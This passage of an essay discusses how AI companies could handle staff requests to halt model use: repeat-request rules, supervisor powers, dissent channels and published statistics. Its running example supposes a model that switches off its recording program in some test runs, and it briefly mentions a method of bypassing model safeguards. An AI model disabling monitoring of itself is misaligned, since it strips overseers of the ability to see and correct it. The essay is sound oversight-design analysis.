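The company should therefore be able to penalize a staff member only if it proves to somebody outside the dispute that she did not believe what she reported. Punishing people merely for being wrong would silence honest staff, and a careful liar could escape punishment by saying only that she was worried.

### One evaluator asks three times

A single case makes the difference between the rules easier to see. Suppose a company's staff use a model every day, though its release is still months away. An evaluator finds that the model switched off its recording program in three of two hundred test runs.

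On day 1 she files a stop request against the internal use. The company refuses, because a bug in the test could explain the logs. On day 11 she asks again with the same logs. On day 21 she asks a third time with a new result. She has rebuilt the test around a different recording program, and the model switched that off too, in nine of four hundred runs, so a bug in the original test is now an unlikely explanation.

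In this example, each hearing takes two days, and work stops until the ruling. The company accepts her argument if it hears the new result. The last column counts only the days spent waiting for a ruling.

| Rule | Day 1: first request | Day 11: same evidence | Day 21: new result | Days of work held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Heard | Heard | Heard | 6 |
| Two requests a year | Heard | Heard | Not heard until next year | 4 |
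| New evidence for a repeat | Heard | Read, then closed | Heard | 4 |
| Co-signature, after a colleague spends a day checking | Heard on day 2 | Colleague declines to sign | Heard on day 22 | 4 |
| Different decision-maker for a repeat | Heard | Heard by someone new | Heard by someone new | 6 |
| One-day hold unless extended | Heard, one-day hold | Heard, one-day hold | Heard, hold extended to two days | 4 |
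| Penalty for proven bad faith | Heard | Heard | Heard | 6 |

At $5 million a day, the cap and the new-evidence rule each cut the company's cost of delay from $30 million to $20 million. But the cap blocks the request based on the new result, the only one of the three that should have changed the decision. The evaluator could have avoided this by saving her second request, but on day 11 she didn't know what the new test would show.

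The new-evidence rule does worse if the company misjudged the original logs. A different reviewer might have recognised the danger on day 12, ten days before the ruling on the new result, and staff would not have used a dangerous model in the meantime.

Now suppose she invented the danger to annoy a rival team and has no new result to offer. With no limit, her three requests still stop work for six days. The cap reduces that to four days, and the one-day hold reduces it to three. The new-evidence rule allows only the first two days. The penalty saves no time unless somebody can prove what she believed.

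The company could combine two of the rules. A first request, or one with new evidence, would halt work. A repeat with the same evidence would go to a different reviewer while work continued. The honest evaluator would then get all three hearings with four days of delay, and the obstructer would cause two days. But if the original logs did show an urgent danger, the model would keep running during the hearing on day 11, so the new reviewer should be able to impose a hold as soon as the logs worry him.

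Modern trains similarly separate the alarm from the brake. If a passenger uses the alarm at a platform, it applies the brakes. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where people can leave safely. This works only if somebody answers the alarm. Perez describes how smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park in 2013. Passengers used the alarm but "perceived little or no response", and about thirteen of them, including children, climbed down onto the track. An evaluator whose repeat request doesn't halt anything also needs a prompt reply, or she may reasonably conclude that nobody is listening and call a journalist.

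### Rules for the person who orders the stop

Someone with the power to stop work can misuse it as well. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who want an outside supervisor with a veto over certain actions, list rules that her contract would need:

- **Evidence.** The contract sets out what evidence a stop requires and how long a stop lasts. They accept that a low standard will interrupt safe work and a high one will let dangers through.
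- **Emergency stops.** The supervisor can impose a short stop at once, but only an independent body can extend it.
- **Appeal.** The company can challenge a stop quickly.
- **Overrides.** Whoever overrides a stop has to put a name and a reason on record, and the record is public.
- **Decisions not to act.** The supervisor also records when she considered a stop and decided against it, and someone reviews those decisions.

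The last rule, which requires a supervisor to explain why she let a training run continue, is the least obvious and may be the most useful, because it makes her less likely to let the run continue by default. Credit Suisse's supervisor never used its strongest power, and people can fail to use a power even when a rule tells them to. Perez notes that pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when their approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of such approaches.

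The weakest part of the plan is the independent body. In their outline, it has five to seven members who read companies' statements about who holds which powers and publish updates every six months. The outline also includes emergency statements when someone orders a stop, but the body would not inspect models. It would need technical staff and a much faster procedure to decide within a day or two whether to extend a stop over nine strange runs.

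A dispute in June 2026 shows why such rules matter. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated method of bypassing the models' safeguards but, according to Perez, disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known. Access returned in stages. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, nineteen days after the order, once Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the method.

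The government may have been right to worry, but outsiders had little evidence to judge by. Under rules like those above, the government would have had to meet a stated standard of evidence, and the order would have expired early unless an independent body agreed to extend it.

The episode also raised the question of when a stopped system can restart, which the list from Rosenbacke and colleagues leaves out. Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and other instruments on AI and found only seven with binding requirements about stopping a system. None of them fully explained when the system could restart.

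### A protected channel for slower disputes

In Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a hypothetical government AI project, the technical team would have to present a safety case to the project's board before training could resume. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that going ahead would not pose an intolerable risk. The people who want to continue would therefore have to show that they can do so safely, whereas the engineers who worried about *Columbia* had to show that the shuttle was unsafe.

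She admits that it may become possible to train very advanced models before anyone can write a convincing safety case for them, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. That may be right for the largest decisions. But if every brief hold required a full safety case before work resumed, any staff member could turn an hour-long halt into a months-long pause. For a short hold, it would make more sense to ask the team to resolve the specific concern, such as why the model switched off its recording program.

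Her emergency pause is for dangers that could arrive within hours. For other disagreements, she proposes a dissent channel that works as follows:

1. An employee or contractor submits a concern about a risk or a dangerous practice. A surrogate can speak for her so that she stays anonymous.
2. A panel of three reviews it. Ideally its members know the subject and are outside her chain of command, and the project's internal auditors could fill the role.
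3. The panel tries to settle the dispute, and does more than pass her opinion upwards.
4. If she thinks the decision fails to deal with her concern, she can appeal.

She also wants the law to protect people who use the channel. American officials say it is "untested" whether existing whistleblower law covers dissent channels. Under one such law, a government contractor has to report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety to qualify for protection. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. That standard would suit the evaluator much better, because she has reasonable grounds for worry but can't yet say exactly what the model would do.

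The channel is closely modelled on the nuclear regulator's, so an AI project would have to avoid copying its faults. The NRC lets contractors submit an opinion but not appeal, and the same rule would leave most outside evaluators without an appeal. The NRC also aims to decide within 135 business days and settle any appeal within another 77, which adds up to about ten months. A newer first stage is more promising. The official who runs the programme can bring the employee and the decision-maker together to try to settle the matter within ten business days, and the formal process continues if they can't agree.

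Governments can move faster than that. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an American system, set up in 1959, that cut the time urgent intelligence warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year. Judging a warning is much harder than delivering it, but a company could at least make sure that a warning doesn't sit in someone's inbox for two days.

### Rivals, secrets, access and blame

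One reasonable objection from companies is that a company that halts work while its competitors continue may lose its lead without making the world any safer. This is a serious argument against a long pause by one company, but a weak one against a two-day hold that settles a specific doubt. For longer stops, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that binding commitments take effect only when a set number of companies have signed, as many treaties do. That protects whoever signs first but does nothing about a company that never signs, so they also want investors, insurers and cloud providers to insist on supervision, and expect that laws will eventually be needed.

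Holds can also reveal secrets. If a company suddenly postpones a launch, rivals and hackers may guess that the model has a flaw, and a detailed public record could help them find it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish that a decision was made and its outcome, keep the evidence with the supervisor, and give a reason and a time limit for anything withheld. This seems a fair compromise for most cases. The need for secrecy is a reason to keep the public notice short, but a reviewer inside the company can still read the evaluator's logs.

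A new-evidence rule has a more awkward problem, because the company usually controls the evidence. If it refuses to let the evaluator rerun her test, she can't produce a new result, and the company can reject her request for lacking one. For example, METR and Redwood Research could not query the model involved when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a company grant an evaluator's requests for information unless it has a specific reason not to, and that it tell her the reason. The best fix would go further and treat an unexplained refusal of access as grounds for a new hearing, so that she would get either the data or a second reviewer.

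Employees also need access to safety information. A version of OpenAI's safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lets staff request a summary of test results and of the internal safety group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive information. A summary would help an employee find out whether the reviewers had missed something, but she would probably need the underlying data to prove it.

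The last objection is that publishing the names of people who override warnings will make them defensive. A manager who fears seeing his name in a newspaper may grant every hold, even weak ones, or avoid putting anything in writing. If reviewers judge the decision and not its outcome, as Rosenbacke and colleagues want, a careful record would protect him, though they concede that this only narrows the problem. Newspapers and courts may be less willing to make that distinction. Recording who granted each long hold would also help, because managers would then have to justify caution too. A company could start by showing the names only to its board and the supervisor, which would put some pressure on managers without exposing them to the public.

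### What a company could publish

Perez had two AI models classify reports of harm from an incident database, and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he analysed. This suggests that people often fail to intervene, but it can't show how many stops a procedure should produce, because a database of harm leaves out the cases where a stop prevented the harm, as well as every needless stop.

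A count for a single company is just as hard to interpret. The table gives one year's figures for two invented companies of similar size that each lose about 10% of their staff in a typical year.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Stop requests | 15 | 60 |
| Stops ordered | 12 | 2 |
| Decisions changed without a stop | 0 | 25 |
| Overrides | 3 | 33 |
| Typical time to a ruling | 9 days | 7 hours |
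| Requesters who left within a year | 5 | 6 |

Company A's staff may be asking for stops only when a danger is obvious, although its record of six times as many stops and far fewer overridden requests makes it look more careful. They wait nine days for an answer, and a third of those who asked have since left. At Company B, people ask early and get an answer the same day, and managers often fix the problem before anyone has to halt work. Company B also does much better on decisions changed after a challenge, the measure that Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer.

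Company B's record could still look better than it is, because a changed decision might mean only that someone corrected a typing error in a test plan. It should therefore publish a sentence on each change and the reason for each override. Both companies should also report their slowest answers and any requests still open, since a company can improve its typical time by leaving the hardest cases undecided. They could test the procedure by filing a made-up stop request on a Friday evening and seeing who answers, much as the US State Department runs exercises in which staff practise delivering an urgent warning in under ten minutes.

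An agency can publish records of staff dissent, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does. It has charted how many documents its staff formally refused to endorse each year from 2007 to 2019. The Dissenter's *US Government Employees View Dissent Channels As Risky* reports that, unlike the State Department, the NRC also publishes the subjects of dissents, how it resolved them and what staff think of the procedure.

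Later outcomes for the people who file requests are harder to measure. If 10% of staff normally leave each year and two of ten requesters leave, that is double the normal rate, but at least two would leave by chance about a quarter of the time. Publishing details about such a small group can also reveal who they are. When the NRC released its study of reprisals in *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), it blacked out how many dissenters had answered a confidential survey and what they had said, because there were so few of them.

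The unredacted part of the study found that fear of reprisal might be discouraging staff from speaking up, but it found no conclusive evidence that reprisals were pervasive. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, interpreted the same study more negatively. Congress later required the NRC to report on its follow-up.

AI companies could reduce this uncertainty by giving an outside body confidential records of pay, promotions and departures for everyone who files a stop request and for similar colleagues who don't. The body could combine records from several companies and years before publishing anything, which would make the figures more reliable and the people harder to identify.
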